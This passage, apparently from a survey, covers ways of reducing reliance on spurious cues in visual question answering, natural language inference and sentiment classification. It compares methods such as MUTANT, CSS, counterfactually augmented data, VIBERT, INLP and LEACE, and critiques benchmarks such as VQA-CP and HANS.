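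The accuracies are lower than in most papers on VQA-CP because Patil and colleagues trained LXMERT from scratch. The published version of LXMERT had already been trained on the dataset used to build VQA-CP, including questions now in the test set. Patil and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of about a point could be partly due to chance in training.

Their methods produced two better results. On GQA-OOD, which separates questions with common answers from questions with rare ones, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 56.4% with ATE-D and 56.8% with TE-D, without falling on the ordinary version of the dataset. The comparison did not include D-VQA. They also measured how much of a model's certainty remained when they masked everything in a question except an opening such as "Are these". Both methods lowered this share for the two openings they tried.

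The toaster example suggests that TE-D should do best when irrelevant objects in the picture mislead the model. Patil and colleagues tested this on pictures with such objects edited out, which should not change the answer. Ordinary training scored 35.0% on these pictures, TE-D 36.7% and the complete D-VQA 44.6%.

### How people build the new examples

Whereas the cut-and-paste cow images changed the cue and kept the label, augmentation for visual question answering usually keeps the cue (the question's first words) and changes the correct answer, so that the same opening appears with many answers.

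MUTANT, the method of Gokhale and colleagues, does this by editing objects. If a picture shows three people and the question is "How many people are there?", a program removes one of them, an image generator fills the gap, and the answer becomes "two". Removing every instance of an object turns "yes" into "no". For questions about colour, the program inverts the object's colours and changes the answer to match, even if this gives a banana an unrealistic colour. Other edits change the question. "Is the lady holding the baby?" becomes "Is the lady not holding the baby?" or "Is the cat holding the baby?", and the answer flips. The program produced about 679,000 examples, roughly one and a half for each original.

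These edits depend on outlines of the objects, which people had already drawn for this image collection, and on templates for changing questions. The program treats an object as relevant if the question mentions it. Some of the new labels are also doubtful. Gokhale and colleagues give the example of a man in a blue shirt and the negated question "What is not the color of the man's shirt?" The answer is labelled "Magenta", although any colour but blue would be correct.

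MUTANT also changes the training objective. One addition predicts the question type and restricts the model to answers possible for that type, such as any number for "How many". Another requires the predicted answers to an original and its edited copy to differ as much as the true answers do. On UpDn, an older and smaller network than LXMERT, the new examples alone raised VQA-CP accuracy from 39.7% to 50.2%, and the changes to the objective raised it further to 61.7%.

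*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) introduces counterfactual samples synthesising (CSS), which masks the objects in an image that matter for the answer. It needs neither human-drawn outlines nor an image generator. To find the objects, CSS first selects those whose names resemble the nouns in the question and answer. For each one, it sums the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to the object's features, which estimates how much the object contributes to that answer. It then masks the smallest set of objects that accounts for more than 65% of the total after exponential weighting.

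To label the masked picture, CSS shows the model only the important objects. If the model answers correctly from those, CSS stops counting that answer as correct for the masked picture. For example, a picture of a man with a green tie becomes a picture without the tie, labelled "not green". CSS also masks important words in the question, but it keeps the opening words, which it identifies from the question-type labels supplied with VQA-CP. The model being trained selects the important objects and words, so a badly biased model may select the wrong ones.

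That may be one reason why CSS did little by itself. On plain UpDn it raised accuracy from 39.7% to 41.2%, a smaller gain than TE-D's on LXMERT. It helped much more when added to LMH, raising accuracy from 52.5% to 59.0%. LMH trains a question-only model alongside the main one and computes the loss from their combined prediction. If the question-only model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the main model is undecided, the combined prediction is close to 90%. A picture for which "yes" is right then produces little loss, so the main model learns mostly from the exceptions.

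Combining methods does not always help. When Gokhale and colleagues added LMH to MUTANT, the UpDn model's accuracy fell from 61.7% to 55.4%. They suspect that LMH also removed the positive bias that the model had learned from their examples.

### Scoring well by answering the opposite

High scores on VQA-CP may be misleading. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) points out that the benchmark's answer frequencies in training are roughly the inverse of those in test, and that many methods exploit this, some unintentionally. If 80% of the training answers to questions with a particular opening are "no", most of the test answers to such questions are "yes". A program that draws answers in inverse proportion to their training frequency will answer "yes" 80% of the time, without using the picture or the rest of the question.

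Teney and colleagues built this program, which got 83% of the yes/no questions and 49% of the number questions right, more than any published method in their comparison. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, which papers call "other" and which have far more possible answers.

They also trained a model with a penalty, much like D-VQA's use of mismatched pairs, by showing it questions with random pictures and training it to give the original answers a low score. With a strong penalty, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 38.8% to 55.4%. But accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.2% on questions held out from the training set, where the same answers are still common, because the model had partly learned to avoid common answers.

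Two common practices hide this loss. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers choose their settings on the test set, which amounts to knowing how the bias will change. They also retrain the model on the balanced dataset to check its accuracy under ordinary conditions, but that dataset has no lopsided frequencies for the model to invert. Teney and colleagues' penalised model lost 10.5 points on the held-out questions but only 2.7 after such retraining. They recommend testing the same model under both conditions and concentrating on the "other" questions, which are hard to answer by guessing.

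Splitting the published results by question type, as they advise, changes the comparison between the two remedies. The table shows each method's change in accuracy on VQA-CP, in percentage points, relative to the same model without the method.

| Method and base model | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted random guesses, compared with trained UpDn | +40.3 | +37.1 | −43.9 |
| ATE-D, LXMERT | −0.5 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
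| TE-D, LXMERT | +4.2 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| D-VQA, features only, LXMERT | +3.4 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
| D-VQA, complete, LXMERT | +21.4 | +15.8 | +4.6 |
| CSS, UpDn | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| CSS, LMH | +14.6 | +5.0 | +2.7 |
| MUTANT, examples only, UpDn | +19.2 | +23.9 | +4.1 |
| MUTANT, complete, UpDn | +46.6 | +37.8 | +4.7 |

Most of the large gains come from questions on which blind guessing also does well. On the "other" questions, the best augmentation methods lead ATE-D and TE-D by about three points instead of ten or twenty. MUTANT's new examples account for nearly all of its gain there, while its added training objectives help mainly with yes/no and number questions. So augmentation does seem to help models use pictures, though much less than the headline scores suggest.

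*Counterfactual VQA* (2021) raises a different objection: generated examples rebalance the training data, whereas VQA-CP was meant to test whether a model can learn from biased data without absorbing the bias. The objection is fair for comparisons on the benchmark, but it matters less to someone who just wants a model that works and can change the training data.

### Prior knowledge, cost and change

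Augmentation methods differ in how much prior knowledge they need. MUTANT's designers had to know a lot about questions and objects. D-VQA's mismatched pairs need only the premise that a correct answer depends on both the picture and the question, which follows from the task itself. D-VQA's designers did not need to know that the question's first words were the problem, because training on the pairs penalises any answer the model can reach from the question alone.

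Methods that add no data can also benefit from knowing more about the bias. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, studied why counting questions are so hard to correct. In UpDn, the activation of one unit changes steadily with the number of objects in the picture, except that the activation for "2", an overly common answer in training, is out of order. This fault comes from the visual features, so a bias model that receives only the question cannot represent it. Accuracy on number questions was 21.6% when every question type used a question-only bias model, and rose to 47.7% when Zhao and Jiang gave counting questions a separate bias model that also receives the picture. Inverted guessing does about as well on these questions, so the score is weak evidence that the method works, but their analysis of the features does not depend on the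 score.

Patil and colleagues did not measure the resources augmentation requires, since their figures for added computing exclude the production of new examples and experts' time. Zhao and Jiang trained several methods on the same graphics processor, and their timings imply about 200 minutes for D-VQA, 180 for CSS and 190 for GenB, which adds no data. MUTANT takes much longer, about 30 hours on two processors for UpDn. The objection that augmentation is resource-intensive therefore applies to methods that redraw pictures, but hardly at all to those that mask or recombine existing data.

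Patil and colleagues also don't test a bias that keeps changing. VQA-CP contains a single shift, between training and test. ATE-D computes its typical codes once, from the training data, and TE-D learns its bias vectors from the same data. If a new cue appeared after training, either method would need to run again. That would take fairly little compute, since fine-tuning takes only five passes, but D-VQA could also form new mismatched pairs from new data without a redesign. The section "Biases that change between tasks and over time" covers experiments with biases that do change.

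Existing results do show that some corrections perform badly when the old frequencies return. Niu and Zhang (2021), in *Introspective Distillation for Robust Question Answering*, observe that many debiasing methods lose so much accuracy under ordinary conditions that they suit only cases where the test distribution is known in advance. Zhao and Jiang's own method is an example. It scores 61.9% on VQA-CP but 58.1% on the balanced dataset, where plain UpDn scores 63.5%. The LXMERT version of MUTANT did better. Trained on VQA-CP and not retrained, it scored 69.5% there and 67.6% on the standard test of the original task, though it started from the published LXMERT, which had already been exposed to the data.

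### Current vision-language models

All these experiments used fairly small models that learned a bias from one dataset. Zhao and Jiang excluded large pretrained models because training on massive data makes the answer frequencies less lopsided. That may be true of how often each answer follows a question's first words, but large models have a related problem with their knowledge of the world.

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count. The models averaged 17% accuracy and often gave the number for the familiar version. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background had helped trigger the wrong answers. Accuracy rose to about 40% with longer reasoning, then declined as the models reasoned further.

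*CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, May 2026) shows the same weakness in a larger comparison. It paired ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while human accuracy fell from 98.9% to 97.5%. When the models were wrong, they mostly gave the usual number.

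A wrong answer of this kind can have several causes, and newer tests try to separate them. *VTK-Bench* (2026) describes one such test, VLind-Bench, which checks whether a model has the relevant common knowledge, then whether it perceives the picture correctly, and then tests its reliance on language. Without the first two checks, a model that cannot detect the fourth stripe looks the same as one that detects it and answers "three" anyway.

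Gavrikov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. The models' internal activations partly contained the information needed for the right answer, but the models attended less to the counted parts when they gave the usual number. This favours remedies that change how a model uses the information already in its representation. Training on more altered pictures, like MUTANT's strangely coloured bananas, would require someone to choose which of the countless facts about rabbits, logos and other things the pictures should contradict.

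## Counterfactual examples for film reviews and sentence pairs

MUTANT's designers had to decide which parts of a picture or question their program should change. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had hundreds of paid editors decide what to change in texts for two tasks, without telling them about any bias.

In the first task, a model decides whether an IMDb film review is positive or negative. In the second, natural language inference, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the question open (neutral). The sentence pairs came from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 pairs. Paid workers created it by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis of each kind for each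 caption.

Both datasets contain spurious cues. Simple classifiers learn to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. In SNLI, workers who needed a false sentence often denied what the caption described, so "nobody" in a hypothesis signals a contradiction. A network given only the hypotheses, without the captions, labeled 69% of them correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%.

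### Flipping the label by hand

Each editor received a text and a new label. Editors were told to revise the text so that the new label was correct, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

The editor kept the words "sports movie", so they now occur in one negative review and one positive one. The same is true of every other word the editor kept, whether or not anybody had noticed that it was a cue. Editors therefore didn't need to know the bias, only what makes a review positive, which any reader knows. Most augmentation for visual question answering also keeps the cue and changes the label.

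For the sentence pairs, editors changed either the hypothesis or the premise. One premise described students in a lecture hall, which entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors." An editor changed the hypothesis to place the students on a soccer field, which contradicts the premise. Editors revised each of the two sentences towards each of the two other labels, so each original pair yielded four edited ones.

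The final datasets contain 2,440 edited reviews (1,707 for training) and 9,064 edited sentence pairs (6,664 for training). Workers took about five minutes to edit a review and four to edit a sentence. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per edit and $0.15 each time another worker checked an edited pair. They inspected the reviews themselves over four weeks, rejecting about 2%, and discarded about 9% of the sentence data. The study cost $10,778.14, or about 94 cents for each edit in the final datasets.

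They then trained several models, including BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. The table shows its accuracy on reviews.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their edited copies | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edited | 93.2% | 93.9% |

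With the same number of examples, the edits lowered BERT's accuracy on original reviews by 1.7 points and raised it on edited ones by 9 points. A linear classifier based on word counts improved far more on the edited reviews, from 54.3% to 87.3%. But editors from the same pool wrote the training and test edits, so a model could improve by learning their habits. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones 77% of the time. Results on texts from other sources are therefore more convincing. The edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

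Sentence pairs were harder.

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,700 original and 6,600 edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edits weakened the cues in the hypotheses. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the hypothesis-only network on the edited pairs alone, its accuracy on original pairs was 32.4%, no better than chance. But BERT's accuracy on edited hypotheses improved more from half a million ordinary pairs than from the edits.

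### The same number of ordinary examples

Editing takes time that workers could spend writing new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared editing with writing new examples in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that was pretrained on more text, on three datasets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and only the 1,700 originals. They tested the models on MNLI, whose sentence pairs are based on ten kinds of text, while SNLI's are based on photo captions.

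Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than the same number of ordinary pairs did. Other researchers had found that writing a new pair takes about as long as editing one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for edits as training data. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences against 60,200 in the ordinary one, as one would expect when editors may change only a few words.

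One test appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which adds a negation without changing the correct answer. Models trained with the edits did worse on it than models trained on the 1,700 originals, so the edits probably strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

### What the editors never changed

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis, which follows from the premise, is that the two children are eating something. An editor can make it contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three".

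If there are 50 such entailments and every editor changes the verb, the verb agrees with the premise in all 50 entailments and in none of the 50 resulting contradictions. The number of children agrees in all 100 pairs, so it goes with both labels equally often, just as "sports movie" did, and the model learns to ignore it. Given three children eating, the model predicts "entailment". Ordinary data in which 25 contradictions differed in the verb and 25 in the number would have trained the model to check both.

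A core feature that no editor changes therefore looks like a spurious cue. Joshi and He prove that, for a simple linear model, training on edits can be worse than training without them if the edits change too few of the core features.

To see whether this happens in practice, Joshi and He sorted the human edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%. But it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 67.8% on edits that replaced single words, and from 69.3% to 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases, a broader type, transferred better to other types. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they mixed more types without increasing the number of examples.

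They also found that the edits helped on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. With more examples, ordinary pairs worked better, presumably because each new batch contains new kinds of difference, while editors keep making the same changes. This may also be why editing worked better for reviews. Reviewers usually express their opinion in several places, and the editor has to change them all, whereas changing one word is enough to make two sentences contradict each other.

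Because the editors did not know about the bias, their edits also strengthened it. Inserting "not" is often the quickest way to make a true sentence false, and contradictions were even more common among the edited hypotheses with a negation than among the originals with one. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation without being contradictions, RoBERTa scored 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the edits. The edits strengthened a second cue as well, the tendency of entailed hypotheses to repeat the premise's words. Human editing can start before anyone has identified a bias, but it would probably work better if editors knew which cues to avoid, and Huang and colleagues suggest giving them expert guidance of this kind.

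### When language models write the edits

Language models have made the editing much cheaper. Recent prices for this exact job are hard to find, but the prices of two similar jobs are a rough guide. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of model-written preference data, pairs of answers labelled by which is better, at 1.0 to 1.9 cents per pair. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes a pipeline for counterfactual charts that produced 10,428 valid pairs for $499, or 4.8 cents each, about a twentieth of the price of Kaushik and colleagues' edits. In that pipeline, 0.8% of the attempts failed.

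For sentence pairs, Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, automated both the editing and the search for cues. A program scores every two-word phrase *w* in the hypotheses for each label:

score = ln(number of times *w* occurs with the label) × ln(P(label | *w*) / P(label)).

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, only with contradictions, which gives it a score of about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.2. "In the" is much more common but scores only about 2.4 because it is only weakly associated with the label. For hypotheses that contain any of the 20 highest-scoring phrases, GPT-5-mini rewrites the premise so that the label changes. Two models then judge each edit, which is kept only if both approve. The training set contains 14,631 of these edits, which took at least about 44,000 model calls, one to write each edit and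 two to judge it.

Román Jaimes found that the share of cases where ELECTRA-Small, a small network, got both an original pair and its edited copy right rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Training on the new set alone cut accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4% to 84.1%, but mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary pairs on every pass limited the fall to one point. The same pipeline also produced the test edits, so part of the gain may again come from learning patterns in how the edits were made. The search can find only cues that are phrases in the hypothesis, so it misses word overlap between the two sentences.

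The share of faulty model-written edits depends on the task and on who judges them. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) gave three open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters a single plain prompt and counted how often the edit changed a BERT classifier's answer. The edits changed it for 59% to 92% of film reviews, but for only 40% to 53% of SNLI hypotheses. Their own method, in which the model criticises its failed edit and tries again, raised these shares to at least 98% for reviews and 68% to 77% for hypotheses. Stronger models would probably need fewer attempts.

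These figures count changed predictions, though, so they can miss good edits and include bad ones. For example, inserting "nobody" can easily make a biased classifier answer "contradiction", even when the edit is wrong. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) reports that the measured share depends heavily on which model judges the edits. People rated 45 edits from each of three datasets, and the judges that agreed with them best were models that were unrelated to the one that wrote the edits and had no special training for the task.

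Evidence is mixed on whether such edits work as well as human ones. In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a language model to break each text into short statements, rewrite those that determine the label and assemble a new text. To find those statements, they train several classifiers and treat words that matter to most of them as core and words that matter to only a few as spurious. The bias doesn't have to be named in advance, but the method assumes that the classifiers rely on different spurious cues. If they all rely on a spurious word such as "nobody", the method counts it as core.

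On ordinary test data, BERT scored 95.4% on film reviews and 90.1% on SNLI with CoBA, compared with 93.2% and 88.0% with the human edits. With the newer ModernBERT, the human edits gave very slightly higher scores on both. The human edits cover only a small part of each dataset, which gives CoBA one advantage in this comparison.

Tests on human-edited examples better measure reliance on spurious cues. In these tests, CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 70.2% to 75.8% on sentence pairs and from 52.3% to 87.2% on reviews. The second gain looks too large because Jin and colleagues' baseline of 52.3% is suspiciously low. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored between 82% and 88% on edited reviews without training on any edits.

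Other results are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that their edits improved accuracy on human-edited tests, and that better edits helped more. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that model-written edits made a classifier of English sentence pairs less accurate on human-edited pairs. Some variety seems to help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), Howard, Singer and colleagues allowed larger changes to film reviews than human editors had made, and in some settings their reviews worked better than the human edits. But making counterfactuals cheaply doesn't remove the problem that Joshi and He identified. In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning* (2024), API calls for two experiments cost about $400, but the advantage of model-written counterfactuals began to shrink once people had labelled more than 70 real examples.

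### Squeezing the representation

Methods that act on the representation avoid the question of what to edit. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, limit how much information about a sentence pair can reach the final classifier. Their model, VIBERT, converts BERT's representation into a mean and a variance for each coordinate of a new vector *z*. In training, the classifier sees a random draw from these distributions. The loss is

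β × KL(*p*(*z* | *x*), *r*(*z*)) + prediction error,

where *x* is the input, *r* is a distribution that doesn't depend on it, and KL measures how far the two distributions differ. If *r* has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 costs about 3.8. A coordinate that matches *r* costs nothing, but it carries only noise. The model therefore pays for every piece of information it keeps, and β sets the price.

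Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues assume that a few deep features can replace many superficial ones, so a model whose capacity is limited by a bottleneck will keep the deep ones without anyone having to name the bias. Patil and colleagues base TE-D on nearly the opposite assumption, that the simplest predictive information is the bias. Each assumption may suit the data it was used on. A bottleneck would probably keep a single cue word like "nobody", but SNLI has a great many such cues.

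The bottleneck helped in the experiments. After training on 6,000 SNLI pairs, VIBERT beat plain BERT on 13 of 15 test sets, and its average gain across all 15 was 5.5 points. It gained 2.6 points on the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. Training took 4% longer. But Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled development data from the same source. A user who doesn't yet know where the model will be used has no such data. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that also has settings to tune, gained 1 point on average.

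VIBERT can be roughly compared with human editing on MNLI, because both studies trained BERT on a few thousand SNLI pairs and tested it on MNLI. VIBERT raised accuracy by 4.4 points from 60.5% on one half of MNLI's public test data, and by 5.0 points from 61.8% on the other. In Joshi and He's experiment, replacing ordinary pairs with human edits raised accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%. The true difference between these gains is probably smaller, because only VIBERT's settings were chosen with the help of MNLI data.

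### Results on HANS

The best-known test for spurious cues in this task is HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial pairs in which the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", despite nearly identical wording. Half the pairs are entailments, so a model that treats word overlap as entailment scores 50%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not include HANS among their 15 test sets. The human edits help little on HANS, since RoBERTa models scored below 10% on the non-entailment pairs whether or not they were trained with the edits.

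Scores on HANS from different studies are hard to compare. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, note that published results for plain BERT range from 50.0% to 62.5%. Their own two implementations scored 54% and 69% despite having the same architecture. They also tried a projection method called HEX, which trains a second, naive model on superficial features and removes its representation from BERT's. With HEX, BERT scored 50.6% on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 83.7% to 56.3%, so the projection had removed much of the information the task requires.

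*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) does better with a gentler approach. It uses a very small network as the biased model and, as in LMH, computes the training loss from the two models' combined prediction. BERT's accuracy rose from 10% to 36% on non-entailments where the hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise, and from 18% to 54% where it is a complete clause of the premise. But accuracy on entailments fell from over 99% to between 72% and 86%, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 81.2%. The method averaged about 68% across all parts of HANS.

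Changing the data can achieve the same. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a method that generates new sentence pairs and filters out those that would strengthen known kinds of cue. One version scored 67.7% on HANS, which its authors consider comparable to strong combined-prediction methods. Neither remedy clearly leads on HANS, and a larger model may help more than either. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa-large reached 80% to 82% with ordinary training.

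Like VQA-CP, HANS has no development set, and *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) acknowledges choosing models on the test set. Its methods gained 4.4 and 7.4 points, using a biased model built from hand-written measures of word overlap. Both their design and the choice of settings therefore relied on identifying a specific bias beforehand.

A model can score higher on HANS while its representation still contains the cue. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that every debiasing method it examined improved results on HANS's non-entailments but made the bias easier to extract from the model's internal vectors. VIBERT, by contrast, made the bias harder to extract. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze the models and trained a new classifier on the hypotheses' vectors alone, it recovered the SNLI label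 53.7% of the time from plain BERT and 36.7% from VIBERT, where chance is 33%. This could matter to anyone who later refits the final layer on new data, because the new classifier can use any cue that remains in the representation.

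## Erasing gender from biographies used to predict occupation

VIBERT made a cue harder to extract from a representation without anyone naming the cue. Many other representation methods need someone to name the cue and label it in every example used for fitting. The standard test of such methods is to predict a person's occupation from a short biography, with gender as the unwanted cue.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies for *Bias in Bios* by searching a web crawl for lines that open with a name and an occupation. They removed the opening sentence of each biography and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The dataset covers 28 occupations, of which the largest is professor (118,400 biographies) and the smallest is rapper (1,406). Labelling gender takes almost no work because a program can infer it from the pronouns, though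 De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this method recognises only two genders.

For each occupation, they measured bias as the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier correctly identified. A classifier based on word counts identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier identified, so a recruiter who used it to find candidates would make the imbalance worse. Later studies combine the 28 gaps into their root mean square, which gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.22.

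Unlike the grass behind a cow, gender still helps to predict the label at test time, because the test biographies have the same gender imbalances as the training biographies. A method that removes gender can therefore lose some average accuracy without having damaged anything else.

### Deleting and swapping words

The simplest remedy is to remove explicit signs of gender from the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. This requires knowing that gender is the problem, but it doesn't require gender labels. Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gender gaps shrank, though some remained very large.

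To see how much gender information was left, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict gender from the shortened biographies, using 42,000 examples with equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations. The classifiers were right 65.5% of the time with word counts and 68.2% with a recurrent neural network, where chance is 50%. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Deleting these five words as well would be easy, but many others are slightly more common in one gender's biographies, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting them all would not be feasible. The occupation classifier also gave more attention to "women" once the pronouns were removed.

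Users also have to delete gendered words from the biographies they classify after training. A network trained on the shortened biographies paid much more attention to the word "she" in a test biography than a network trained on the full text did. The word was absent from the shortened biographies, but the network started from pretrained word vectors, which already carry information about it.

The counterfactual version of this remedy swaps gendered words instead of deleting them, so "he" becomes "she" and the rest of the biography stays the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues used swapping only as a test. After they removed first names and swapped the other words on the list, the predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies when the classifier used word counts, 4.6% when it used a recurrent network and 12.2% when it used averaged word vectors. Adding swapped copies to the training data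 would also make "he" and "she" equally common within each occupation, just as the pasted backgrounds did for cows and camels. But swapping misses the same words as deletion, such as "husband". De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that a swapped biography is not the one the person would have had if they were another gender, because many other things in it would differ.

### Projecting out one direction after another

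Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, left the text alone and removed gender from the representation. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. Its weights form a vector *w*.
2. Project the direction of *w* out of every representation, so that this classifier can no longer tell anyone apart.
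3. Train a new gender classifier on what remains, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that a classifier scores as zero. One round is rarely enough to remove gender, because it shows up along many directions. For BERT, whose representations have 768 dimensions, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 rounds.

They fitted the projection on 255,710 training biographies, all with gender labels. In each round they trained the gender classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen occupation, because gender might otherwise be unrecoverable across the whole dataset but still recoverable among nurses. This step also needs occupation labels, which anyone training an occupation classifier already has.

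Another of their experiments, on vectors for single words, shows why the labels matter. They removed ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he", but a linear classifier could still separate words associated with men from words associated with women 80.7% of the time. After ten rounds of INLP, that figure was 54.4%. Even though people knew which bias they were looking for, the directions they chose missed some of it, just as deleting pronouns left some gender information in the text.

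### Equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can learn nothing about gender from the representations if and only if the average representation of the women equals that of the men.

If the average vector for women's biographies equals the average for men's, a linear classifier trained to predict gender can do no better than give everyone the same answer. A linear classifier's average output for each group equals its output for that group's average vector, so both groups have the same average output. Because the usual training losses are convex, giving everyone that average output never increases either group's average loss (Jensen's inequality). Belrose and colleagues also prove the converse for the standard cross-entropy loss. If a constant answer is the best a linear classifier can do, the two average vectors must be equal.

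Projecting out the difference between the two averages makes them equal in one step, so hundreds of rounds are unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that this single projection hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the representations least, measured by the average squared distance:

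r(*x*) = *x* − W⁺PW(*x* − μ)

Here μ is the average of all representations. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. P projects onto the rescaled directions that vary with gender. With two genders, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

r(*x*) = *x* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

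where δ is the difference between the two averages.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four points in two dimensions, which could stand for four biographies. Each point's first coordinate is +1 if the text uses medical vocabulary and −1 if it does not. The second coordinate is the first plus a gender term, which is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

| | Original | After projecting out δ | After LEACE |
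|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, medical | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man, medical | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, not medical | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, not medical | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The average woman is (0, 1) and the average man is (0, −1), so δ is (0, 2). Ordinary projection sets the second number to zero, which also removes the part that reflected medical vocabulary. The variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 1, so LEACE subtracts from the second number only its difference from the first, which is exactly the gender term. Both methods make women and men indistinguishable, but the average squared change is 2 for projection and 1 for LEACE.

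### Scores before and after

On BERT's representations, INLP cut the gender gap by 48% and LEACE by 58%, and LEACE cost less accuracy.

| Method and representation | Occupation accuracy, before → after | Gender gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| INLP, summed word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
| INLP, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
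| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

Erasure also weakened the correlation between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women more than deleting words did. With word vectors, the correlation was 0.86 on De-Arteaga and colleagues' full text and 0.71 after they deleted the listed words. INLP lowered it to 0.43, even though Ravfogel and colleagues left every name and pronoun in the text.

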